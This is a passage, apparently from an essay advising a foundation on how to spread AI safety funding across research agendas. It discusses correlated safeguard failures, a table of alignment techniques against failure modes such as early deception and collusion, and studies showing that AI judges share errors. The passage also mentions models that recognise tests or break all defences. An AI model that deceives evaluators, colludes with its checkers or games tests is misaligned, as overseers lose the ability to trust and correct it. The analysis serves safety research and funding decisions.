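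A score of zero is too harsh, because filtering training data and reading a model's reasoning are different activities, and one might work where the other doesn't. But topic labels don't show whether two agendas would fail for the same reasons, which determines how well one protects against the failure of the other.

Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of the same safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. Judged by its methods, the field does look close to a monoculture. If automated tests turn out to be a poor guide to how AI behaves in use, papers on many different topics will share the problem.

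An effective number also doesn't reflect which topics are missing, because a topic with no papers adds nothing to the sum of squares. Silva and Oduro, whose main concern is racism, found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definition classified most work on bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of 254 papers about race, and only three described the harm in terms of safety.

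The foundation should therefore repeat the calculations with several sets of labels and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. It can rely on the conclusion that Coefficient Giving is by far the largest grantmaker, but not on the conclusion that safety research has about five topics, because that count changes with the labels.

### The missing company money

Counts of conference papers miss work published elsewhere. Silva and Oduro counted two papers on control over six years, whereas Arb Research listed 22 pieces of work on control in one year, because it included blog posts and papers that never went to a conference. Manifund's table is also incomplete. It leaves out government programmes and the chipmaker NVIDIA's promise of computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

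The biggest gap in the funding data is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Suppose five companies each employ 100 people on iterative alignment, at $500,000 a year per person including computing. These figures are invented, but they would add $250 million to the 2025 total of $566 million. With five more large funders, the effective number of funders would nearly double, from 1.85 to 3.6. But all the new money would go to the agenda that already had the most people, so research would become more concentrated even though funding looked more varied.

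Legislators who want to find out whether AI safety is a monoculture could start by requiring companies to report how many people and how much computing power they devote to each kind of safety work. The public would learn more from these reports than from any refinement of the grant tables.

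## Checking whether different approaches fail for the same reasons

Counting approaches is of little use without some idea of how often they fail together. In the earlier example, three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time. But if 30% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats all three, such as a model that can tell when people are testing it, they fail together at least 3% of the time, about thirty times as often as if they were independent.

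The exact chance that n safeguards all fail is

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

where c is the chance of the common cause (3%) and q is the chance that a safeguard fails for its own reasons when the common cause is absent (about 7.2%).

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.003% |
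| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3.000% |

After the third safeguard, adding more of the same kind provides almost no extra protection. A much less reliable safeguard could help more if it failed independently of the others. Even one that failed half the time would cut the 3.04% to 1.5%. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research, where they think funders should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

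Research agendas can hit a similar ceiling. Suppose there is a 60% chance of some obstacle that defeats all five of the foundation's agendas, and that each agenda has a 50% chance of succeeding if the obstacle isn't there. Each one still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%, down from 67% if their outcomes were independent. Funding more agendas with the same weakness can't raise that chance above 40%.

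A capable AI might cause several safety techniques to fail together. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post, favours stacking many techniques but concedes that a powerful enough misaligned AI could break all of them at once. It argues that the AI would not know exactly which defences people had installed. That helps only while the defences stay secret, and researchers publish many of theirs in papers that future models may well be trained on.

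### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai tried to work out which alignment techniques share failure modes, which to their knowledge nobody had studied before. They chose seven techniques that shape an AI through its training or design, and left out monitoring and safety tests.

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
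- AI feedback: another AI does some or all of the rating, following principles that people wrote.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outdo the supervisor instead of copying its mistakes.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood.
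- Representation engineering: researchers find the activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AIs to do, the combined result trains a stronger AI, and the cycle repeats.

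Their seven failure modes are conditions that could defeat many techniques at once.

- Safety tax: a technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers skip it.
- Capability growth: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- Collusion: AIs that should check one another work together against people.
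- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

In the table below, "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable, and a question mark means they consider the matter unclear.

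| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
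| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three rows differ only in that human feedback is not vulnerable to collusion, because only people supply the ratings. A company that already uses human feedback and adds the other two approaches therefore closes none of its five gaps.

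These three techniques are inexpensive and alike for much the same reason, which is that developers can add all of them to the standard recipe. In that recipe, a model first learns most of its abilities from a huge body of text and is then trained further to make it behave. If the model picks up a habit of deception in the first stage, it already has that habit before any of the three techniques is applied. All three also need a person or an AI that can tell good work from bad.

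Scientist AI and iterated amplification depart from that recipe and have fewer weaknesses in the table. But Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break up every task. Dung and Mai doubt that companies in a race would accept either drawback, and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

### Debate with representation engineering

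Dung and Mai see a large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering, which in theory would cover six of the seven failure modes, all except dangerous generalisation. Representation engineering is cheap and copes with capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation. Its main weakness is that a model that learns to deceive during its first stage of training might trick the researchers who later examine it. Debate could expose that deception, because each AI has a reason to point out the other's lies.

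The count of six is generous because representation engineering's low safety tax doesn't reduce debate's. If developers drop debate because of its safety tax, nothing in the pair protects against early deception. If one technique with a low safety tax were enough to cover that failure mode, representation engineering and Scientist AI would be an even better pair, covering all seven. But developers have strong reasons not to accept Scientist AI's safety tax, so in practice they might again end up with only representation engineering.

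The pair also has very little redundancy, though it is much better than no protection. Debate is the only safeguard under early deception, and representation engineering is the only one under capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment or hard evaluation. Dung and Mai add that nobody knows whether debate works in practice or would fit into the standard recipe.

### How far to trust the table

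The table records the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They give reasons for each entry and cite experiments for some, but did not measure how often any two techniques fail together.

A "yes" means only that the technique has a real chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column might still fail at different times. If early deception independently defeats each of them half the time, both fail together a quarter of the time. The entries don't distinguish that case from one in which both are certain to fail. Counting the "yes" entries also gives an unlikely condition as much weight as a likely one.

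The table and the text are inconsistent in places. In the table, iterated amplification is safe from deception and collusion, but according to the text, AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call iterated amplification promising because it is among the techniques with the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, it has four instead of two and no longer belongs in that group. Capability growth is also a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but has a question mark in the table. Both inconsistencies remain in the 2026 conference version.

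So a funder can rely on the first three rows, because those techniques visibly share the same mechanisms. The rows for Scientist AI and iterated amplification deserve much less weight, since nobody has yet built a leading model with either.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some software engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input. By 1986, the Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its flaps. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

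Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before it was tested on a million random ones.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

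Using two universities made no obvious difference, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. The students had separately misunderstood the same pieces of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

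The result annoyed supporters of the method, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had warned from the start that it came from one small program and might not extend to others. But forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same pattern with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the agents the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contained them. Using different agents or programming languages did not eliminate the overlap.

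Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one terrible program caused more than half of all the failures, and most of the improvement came from outvoting it. The circle mistake was common enough to be the majority answer in many votes, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. If that carries over to AI safety, keeping several approaches going protects well against one bad approach but poorly against a misunderstanding that most researchers share.

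Experiments like these can't show whether safeguards against catastrophe fail independently. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that nobody can establish independence by testing when failures have to be extremely rare. A million tests are far too few to show that two safeguards fail together only once in a billion uses. For the worst failures, a funder has to rely on judgements like those in Dung and Mai's table, despite their faults.

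### Language models make the same mistakes

Many safeguards now use one AI to check another. This helps less if the checker misses the first AI's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this danger in software, where the same kind of model may write a program, defend it and test it. A flaw that such models tend to overlook can get past all three stages.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had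 different designs. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A standard score measures how far they go beyond this:

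similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this score so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. They used it to study AI judges and found that the judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against 41%.

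This bears on two of Dung and Mai's seven techniques, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. AI feedback relies on AI judges. In weak-to-strong generalisation, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model improved less when its weaker supervisor made similar mistakes. They also found, across 130 models, that errors became more alike as models became more capable. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people rely on them more.

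Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the formula is

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. People disagree on many of those items, but difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between nine votes and 2.2.

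Newer models' errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model picked the better of two answers at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By Kohli's formula, the three models together count as 1.4 independent votes.

More independence didn't always produce better decisions, though. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were only slightly better than the weaker ones, the mixed panel did better, 71% to 68%. A more independent judge is worth adding if it is nearly as good as the others, but a bad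 one can make the majority vote less accurate.

A panel may miss the right answer even when one of its members gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The difficulty is identifying which member is right, as it was with Krakovna's portfolio.

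These results show that being made by different companies is poor evidence that two models are independent. But the results all come from exam questions and marking tasks, so they don't show that two companies' models would deceive people in the same circumstances, or that two alignment techniques would fail together.

### A checklist for funders

If two techniques work on existing models, the foundation can pay somebody to measure how often both fail on the same attacks. Suppose researchers try the same 1,000 attacks against each technique, and each technique lets 100 through. If the failures are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 50 do, the second technique stops only half of the attacks the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths.

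Goel and colleagues recommend that grantmakers use such measurements, and cite a case where the labels were misleading. Researchers had proposed "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two had similar effects.

Many agendas are too young for such a test. For those, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point. It traces correlated errors in safety research to the AI agents that help with it, the people who review it, and the assumptions and methods that researchers share. In the paper's example, ten papers each find evidence that a new AI is safe. Together they look convincing, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one. A reviewer who compares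 the papers two at a time may miss the connection, so a funder should look at the whole set.

The foundation could put these questions to every agenda that it supports:

- Assumptions: what would have to be true for this work to be useless? Each team should answer separately and in writing. If two teams give the same answer, they are to that extent the same bet.
- Training pipeline: does the technique start from a model that has already learned its abilities from a huge body of text? If so, it inherits whatever went wrong at that stage.
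- Data: do the agendas rely on the same training data, the same test questions or the same few example models?
- Evaluators: who or what decides that the technique works? If AI judges do, the foundation should compare their verdicts with a small set of cases that people have checked carefully, as Hossain and colleagues advise.
- Staff: did the same people design, review and recommend the agendas? Different employers are only weak reassurance, since Knight and Leveson found the same faults at both universities.

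The last section described five agendas: iterative alignment, output filters, monitoring of written reasoning, removal of dangerous training data, and written specifications. Most of them depend on the standard recipe, so the question about assumptions separates them better than the pipeline question does. A model that hides its intentions could undermine iterative alignment, written specifications and the monitoring of its reasoning. Removing dangerous data could still help, because a deceptive model can't easily use knowledge it never acquired. A filter might also block some of its harmful outputs. So the foundation has perhaps two or three different bets against deception instead of five.

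## Dividing a budget among approaches

Suppose the foundation's review leaves two research agendas, A and B, that really are different bets, and A looks more likely to work. The foundation could give A all the money or keep some for B. The well-known theory of diversification in finance solves a different problem.

### What investors get from diversifying

The economist Harry Markowitz founded portfolio theory in 1952. He assumed that investors want a high average return and a low variance, which measures how far returns stray from their average. If an investor puts a share w of the money into one asset and the rest into another, the variance of the whole portfolio is

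σ² = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two assets (the square roots of their variances), and ρ is the correlation between the assets. ρ ranges from −1, when the assets always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together.

Suppose two assets have the same average return and each has a standard deviation of 20%. If their returns are uncorrelated, an investor who puts half the money in each gets the same average return with a standard deviation of 14%. If their returns are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation stays at 20%.

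Investors like smooth returns because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe has no returns to smooth, since the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If the chance of preventing it is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is zero when failure is certain. An agenda with a 46% chance of success has a variance of 0.25 and one with an 18% chance has a variance of 0.15, so a foundation that disliked variance would count the lower figure in favour of the agenda less likely to succeed.

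In online debates among AI safety researchers, those in favour of spreading resources said that if a field puts everything into the option with the highest expected value and that option fails, the whole field fails, as investors have long known. Their example was reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Safety researchers had put a very large part of their effort into it, partly because a few early researchers thought it was the most likely route to powerful AI, and had neglected other work on deep learning that later looked at least as promising.

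An interpretability researcher argued that the analogy with finance was mistaken. Investors will give up some average return to reduce variance, but people in AI safety should simply minimize the chance of a catastrophe. On this view, the allocation should depend on how much each extra person adds to an agenda and which agenda that person is good at. The researcher still thought a diverse portfolio was probably right because of what the field would learn from it, but said this was far from obvious.

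The objection to the analogy is correct, but there are still good reasons to spread money across agendas. The tenth grant to an agenda usually achieves less than the first. One agenda may succeed in exactly the circumstances where another can't. And funding an agenda is often the only way to find out how good it is. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) includes better information among the reasons for a project manager to keep two approaches going.

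Supporters of spreading the budget also had an argument that doesn't depend on finance. Safety may require several things at once, such as a technical solution, a price that developers will accept and a careful culture at the company that builds the AI. If so, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each one, and neglecting any one wastes the work on the others. This is another reason to fund adoption as well as research, but not to fund two rival research agendas, because a second agenda doesn't get a solution adopted.

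### Ten units and two agendas

Now suppose the foundation has ten units of money for A and B. If it spends x units on A and y on B, their chances of success are

A: 0.5(1 − e^(−x/4))

B: 0.2(1 − e^(−y/4))

These numbers are invented. The 0.5 is the chance that A can work at all, however much anyone spends on it, and the 0.2 is that chance for B. The part in brackets is the chance that researchers find the solution if there is one. The first unit makes that chance 22%, and each later unit cuts the remaining chance of missing the solution by 22%, so ten units raise the chance of finding it to 92%.

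The best split depends on how the two agendas are related. The table gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

| Units on A and B | A and B independent | B can work only where A can't | B can work only where A can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 9 and 1 | 47.2% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| 8 and 2 | 47.7% | 51.1% | 44.3% |
| 7 and 3 | 47.5% | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| 5 and 5 | 44.9% | 49.9% | 39.8% |
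| 0 and 10 | 18.4% | 18.4% | 18.4% |

If the agendas are independent, the best split between A and B is about 8 to 2, but it beats backing A alone by less than two percentage points. An equal split does worse than backing A alone. If B can work only in worlds where A can't, the best split is about 7 to 3, and it beats backing A alone by six percentage points.

In the last column, every unit the foundation moves to B lowers the chance of success. A unit does as much good on B as on A if both agendas can work, but it is wasted on B if only A can. So B would need some other advantage, such as lower costs or a better chance of adoption, to justify any funding.

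All this assumes the foundation knows which agenda is better. Suppose instead that the agendas are independent and the foundation has no idea which has the 0.5 and which has the 0.2. If it backs one at random, its chance of success is 32%, the average of 45.9% and 18.4%. An equal split gives 44.9% whichever is better. Disagreement among experts therefore supports a more even split than any one expert would recommend.

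### The rule of equal marginal gains

The best split can be found without trying every possibility. Write a and b for the two agendas' chances of success, and a′ and b′ for how much each chance rises per extra unit of money. If the foundation moves a little money from A to B, the improvement in B matters only if A fails, and the loss to A matters only if B fails. For independent agendas, the move is worth making as long as b′(1 − a) is larger than a′(1 − b). The foundation should stop when the two are equal:

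a′(1 − b) = b′(1 − a)

In the example, a′ is 0.125e^(−x/4) and b′ is 0.05e^(−y/4). Putting these into the rule and cancelling terms leaves

e^(−y/4) = 4e^(−x/4), so x − y = 4 ln 4 ≈ 5.5

So the foundation should give the first 5.5 units to A and divide the rest equally. With ten units, A gets 7.8 and B gets 2.2. If B can work only where A can't, the two chances add up and the rule becomes a′ = b′. The amount that goes to A first then falls to 4 ln 2.5, or about 3.7 units, and the split is 6.8 to 3.2.

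A budget below 5.5 units should all go to A, but only if nobody else is funding either agenda. Suppose other funders have already put eight units into A and nothing into B. A foundation with one unit to spend should then give all of it to B, even though A is the better agenda. The 5.5-unit threshold applies to the whole field's spending, so a small funder can give everything to one agenda and still make the field more varied.

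Those who argued for spreading effort across approaches accepted that each researcher may do best by specialising in one. They worried that if everybody judges the approaches in much the same way, everybody will specialise in the same few.

### When an agenda is worthless until it matures

The example assumed that the first unit of money does the most good. The interpretability researcher expected returns in a small field to increase at first, because research is very hard to do alone, and to diminish only later. Alignment work might even be useless until it is fully mature, in which case the field should put everything into the most promising path.

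Suppose the first three units spent on either agenda pay only for hiring people and building tools, and the earlier formulas apply to whatever is left. Spending all ten units on A then gives a 41% chance of success. A split of 6 to 4 gives only 30% if the agendas are independent, and 31% if B can work only where A can't, because the foundation pays for two sets of preparations and has only four units left for research. If each agenda needed all ten units to reduce the risk at all, any split would have no chance of success.

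The rule of equal marginal gains can mislead a funder here. At the start, one extra unit for B achieves nothing, so a funder who looks only at the next unit would never start funding B. The foundation has to compare whole plans, including one that gives B nothing.

A larger budget can make splitting the better choice. With twenty units, backing A alone gives 49%, but a split of 13 to 7 between independent agendas gives 53%. Preparation then uses less than a third of the money.

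The foundation could ask each team what it would do with half the money it requested. A team that could still answer a useful question is a good candidate for a small grant. If a team could do nothing with half, the foundation should fund it fully or not at all. Teams have a reason to exaggerate how much they need, so it would help to also ask people who have run similar projects.

### Three prototypes for one aircraft

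Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, studied the same choice for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which option is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. He published a fuller analysis in 1961, which Scherer (2011) recounts and criticises in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

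In Nelson's example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each one has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, test them and develop a good one if any are good.

With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6², or 36%. The expected cost is then $20 million for the prototypes, plus 0.64 × $50 million, plus 0.36 × $100 million, or $88 million in total. The last column below adds $1 million for each month of waiting, as Nelson did.

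| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because with a second, the Air Force can often avoid finishing a poor design. Once delay is counted as a cost, building three is best.

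Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time, with the Air Force starting the next only if the last one is poor. With up to three prototypes in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Working in parallel justifies the extra money only if each month saved is worth more than about half a million dollars. A funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years should place a very high value on saving time.

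In Scherer's calculations, the best number of approaches rises when success is more valuable and when each approach is less likely to work. Both conditions hold in AI safety. But he assumes that an extra approach has a fixed price and that paying for it doesn't weaken the others. The foundation has a fixed sum, so each new agenda takes money from the rest. Unlike the foundation, Nelson's Air Force can also learn from a test flight which designs are good, and can count on even a poor design eventually becoming a working aircraft.

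### The Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb

The most famous case of parallel research is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its planners needed fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium, and had four ways to get it. Gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation could each extract uranium-235 from natural uranium, and an early nuclear reactor, called a pile, could make plutonium.

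In May 1942 a committee reviewed all four methods and could not identify a front-runner. Money was readily available and the outcome of the war might depend on the result, so the committee recommended pursuing every method as fast as possible, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Scherer, who counts five approaches, says planners expected each to cost about $100 million.

The planners' opinions of the methods kept changing. In December 1941, Scherer notes, they rated gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge highest. Within a year they gave up on the centrifuge because parts of the model machine kept failing from severe vibration, according to Atomic Archive. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, also had doubts about the plutonium project, according to the Nuclear Museum.

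In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who chaired the committee in charge, sent the government the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*. Six months earlier the planners had hoped to narrow the methods to one or two by then. They still had three, and Bush wrote that it did not seem safe to drop another. Engineers who reviewed the programme thought that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success and that electromagnetic separation, at its capacity then, was not a practical solution.

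Both of the methods that had attracted doubts helped produce the bombs. Electromagnetic separation, combined with gaseous diffusion, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the piles produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. If the planners had backed only the centrifuge, one of their two favourites in 1941, they would probably have had no bomb by 1945.

That insurance was expensive. Bush's report estimated the cost of the whole programme at about $400 million, but it had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

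| Route | Cost to the end of 1945 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | 512 |
| Electromagnetic plant | 478 |
| Plutonium works at Hanford | 390 |
| Thermal diffusion plant, a smaller additional route | 16 |

The Manhattan Project's planners didn't know in 1942 whether the plutonium route would work, so they also built three uranium plants. The plants cost about $1 billion, more than half of the project's total spending.

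The case supports keeping several approaches going when experts cannot rank them, but it is weak evidence about AI safety. It is a single example, and it is famous because it worked. Unlike the foundation, which has a fixed sum to divide, the government also added money as costs rose, so pursuing one route didn't deprive the others of funding.

The biggest difference is that the Manhattan Project had a goal that people could test, and parallel research is much less useful when people can't tell which approach has worked. Engineers could see the centrifuge shake itself apart, and they could measure how much uranium-235 a plant produced. Some doubt remained because, according to Bush's report, only a full explosive quantity could settle whether the material would explode. The explosion in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 settled that for plutonium. An alignment technique that doesn't work can still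 pass every test if the AI has learned to recognise tests, and nobody can safely find out by releasing a superintelligence.

### Whether plentiful money makes omission the main mistake

In 2026 some people argued that, because money for AI safety was becoming plentiful, the main danger for funders was shifting from funding the wrong things to failing to fund good work that didn't fit their usual ways of judging proposals. They wanted funders to back approaches based on different worldviews and different ideas of what counts as knowledge.

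The budget example partly supports them. B's share of the money rises from 22% with ten units to 36% with twenty, and the gain from including it rises from two percentage points to seven. If an independent agenda C is added, with only a 5% chance of being able to work and the same diminishing returns, it should get nothing until the total budget passes 18 units. Funders whose budgets grew past that point would miss C unless they reconsidered approaches they had rejected.

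The largest funder may also be making bigger grants rather than more of them. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving's fund for transformative AI made 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million each. In 2026, up to November, it made 75, averaging $3.2 million. The 2026 average covers only part of the year, and a few very large grants could distort it, so it is weak evidence about what the fund turned down.

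The new money may also take a while to arrive. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value or revenue, for example 80% of it, within two years. One respondent would have guessed more than 10%.

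Even if the money comes, it won't quickly produce experienced researchers. If funders' budgets double but competition for staff raises the cost of research by half, twenty units of money will buy only as much as 13.3 did before. Funders would think they had plenty to spend, but experienced researchers would still be scarce and C still wouldn't deserve a grant.

Mistakes of commission also matter more when researchers are scarce, because people working on a poor approach are unavailable for a better one. In a discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun 2026), a commenter called Buck said that mechanistic interpretability was probably "pretty bad" for AI safety overall because it kept people from other work. Braun's earlier complaint, that jobs and funding favour unambitious research, is closer to the argument about omission.

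The best examples of omission are small grants that larger funders might easily have missed. *Regranting in 2026*, a post in favour of letting individuals give away other people's money at their own discretion, describes two from July 2023: $2,500 to Neuronpedia, its first funding, and $25,000 to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. Neuronpedia and Bloom went on to collaborate on tools that many interpretability researchers use. People who favour such grants picked these successes, and the post can't show how many similar grants achieved nothing. Both grants also went to mechanistic interpretability, and if Buck is right about that field, even these successes may have helped to draw researchers away from something better.

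Money was also plentiful in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The Future Fund, which FTX backed, gave many individuals budgets to distribute. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, sensed that the field might be back in such a period and asked which of the earlier grants had done the most harm. Funders have reason to ask this only if they think they can do harm by making grants, as well as by failing to make them.

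How much harm a bad grant does depends on what it uses up. If it pays for a small study by someone who would otherwise be outside the field, a rich foundation loses little by being wrong and should take more chances. If it hires away scarce researchers or speeds up dangerous capabilities, the foundation's wealth doesn't reduce the harm. People who worry about failing to fund good projects suggest agreeing on how to judge a project when awarding the grant, then reviewing the results after six to twelve months. The foundation could do that for its small grants while still demanding strong evidence for the large ones.

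## Deciding how long to explore before committing

The budget examples so far treated the split as a single decision. But the foundation makes grants every year, so it can see how this year's research turns out before making next year's grants. It can explore (try approaches to learn about them) or exploit (back whichever looks best now).

Statisticians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with different, unknown average payoffs and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The gambler wants to win as much as possible over all the plays.

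### Regret, and a rule for limiting it

A gambler's regret is the gap between what they would win by always playing the best machine and what they actually win. If the best machine pays 0.60 a play on average and another pays 0.30, ten plays on the worse machine add 3 to the regret. Exploring too much adds to regret, but so can exploring too little, because the gambler may settle on the 0.30 machine and never find the better one.

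The upper confidence bound method limits regret by giving a bonus to machines that the gambler knows little about. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it works like this:

1. Play every machine once.
2. Give each machine a score, equal to its average payoff so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays and n is the number on that machine.
3. Play the machine with the highest score.
4. Update the averages and go back to step 2.

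Say the gambler has played an established machine 90 times, for an average of 0.30, and a new one 10 times, for an average of 0.20. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so the scores are 0.62 and 1.16, and the gambler plays the new machine next. If it keeps averaging 0.20, its bonus shrinks, and after 44 more plays the gambler goes back to the established one.

The method works very well over long periods. If the average payoffs never change, its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, so regret roughly doubles between a thousand plays and a million. But a foundation with one round of grants a year will never get near a thousand plays, and it would be absurd to fund 44 more trials of an agenda that already looks worse. With only a few rounds, it's better to work out directly what a trial is worth.

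### What one trial is worth

Suppose the foundation's established agenda reliably yields 0.30 a round, in whatever units the foundation uses to measure safety. A new agenda has a 20% chance of yielding 0.60 a round and an 80% chance of yielding only 0.10. Trying it for one round reveals which yield it has.

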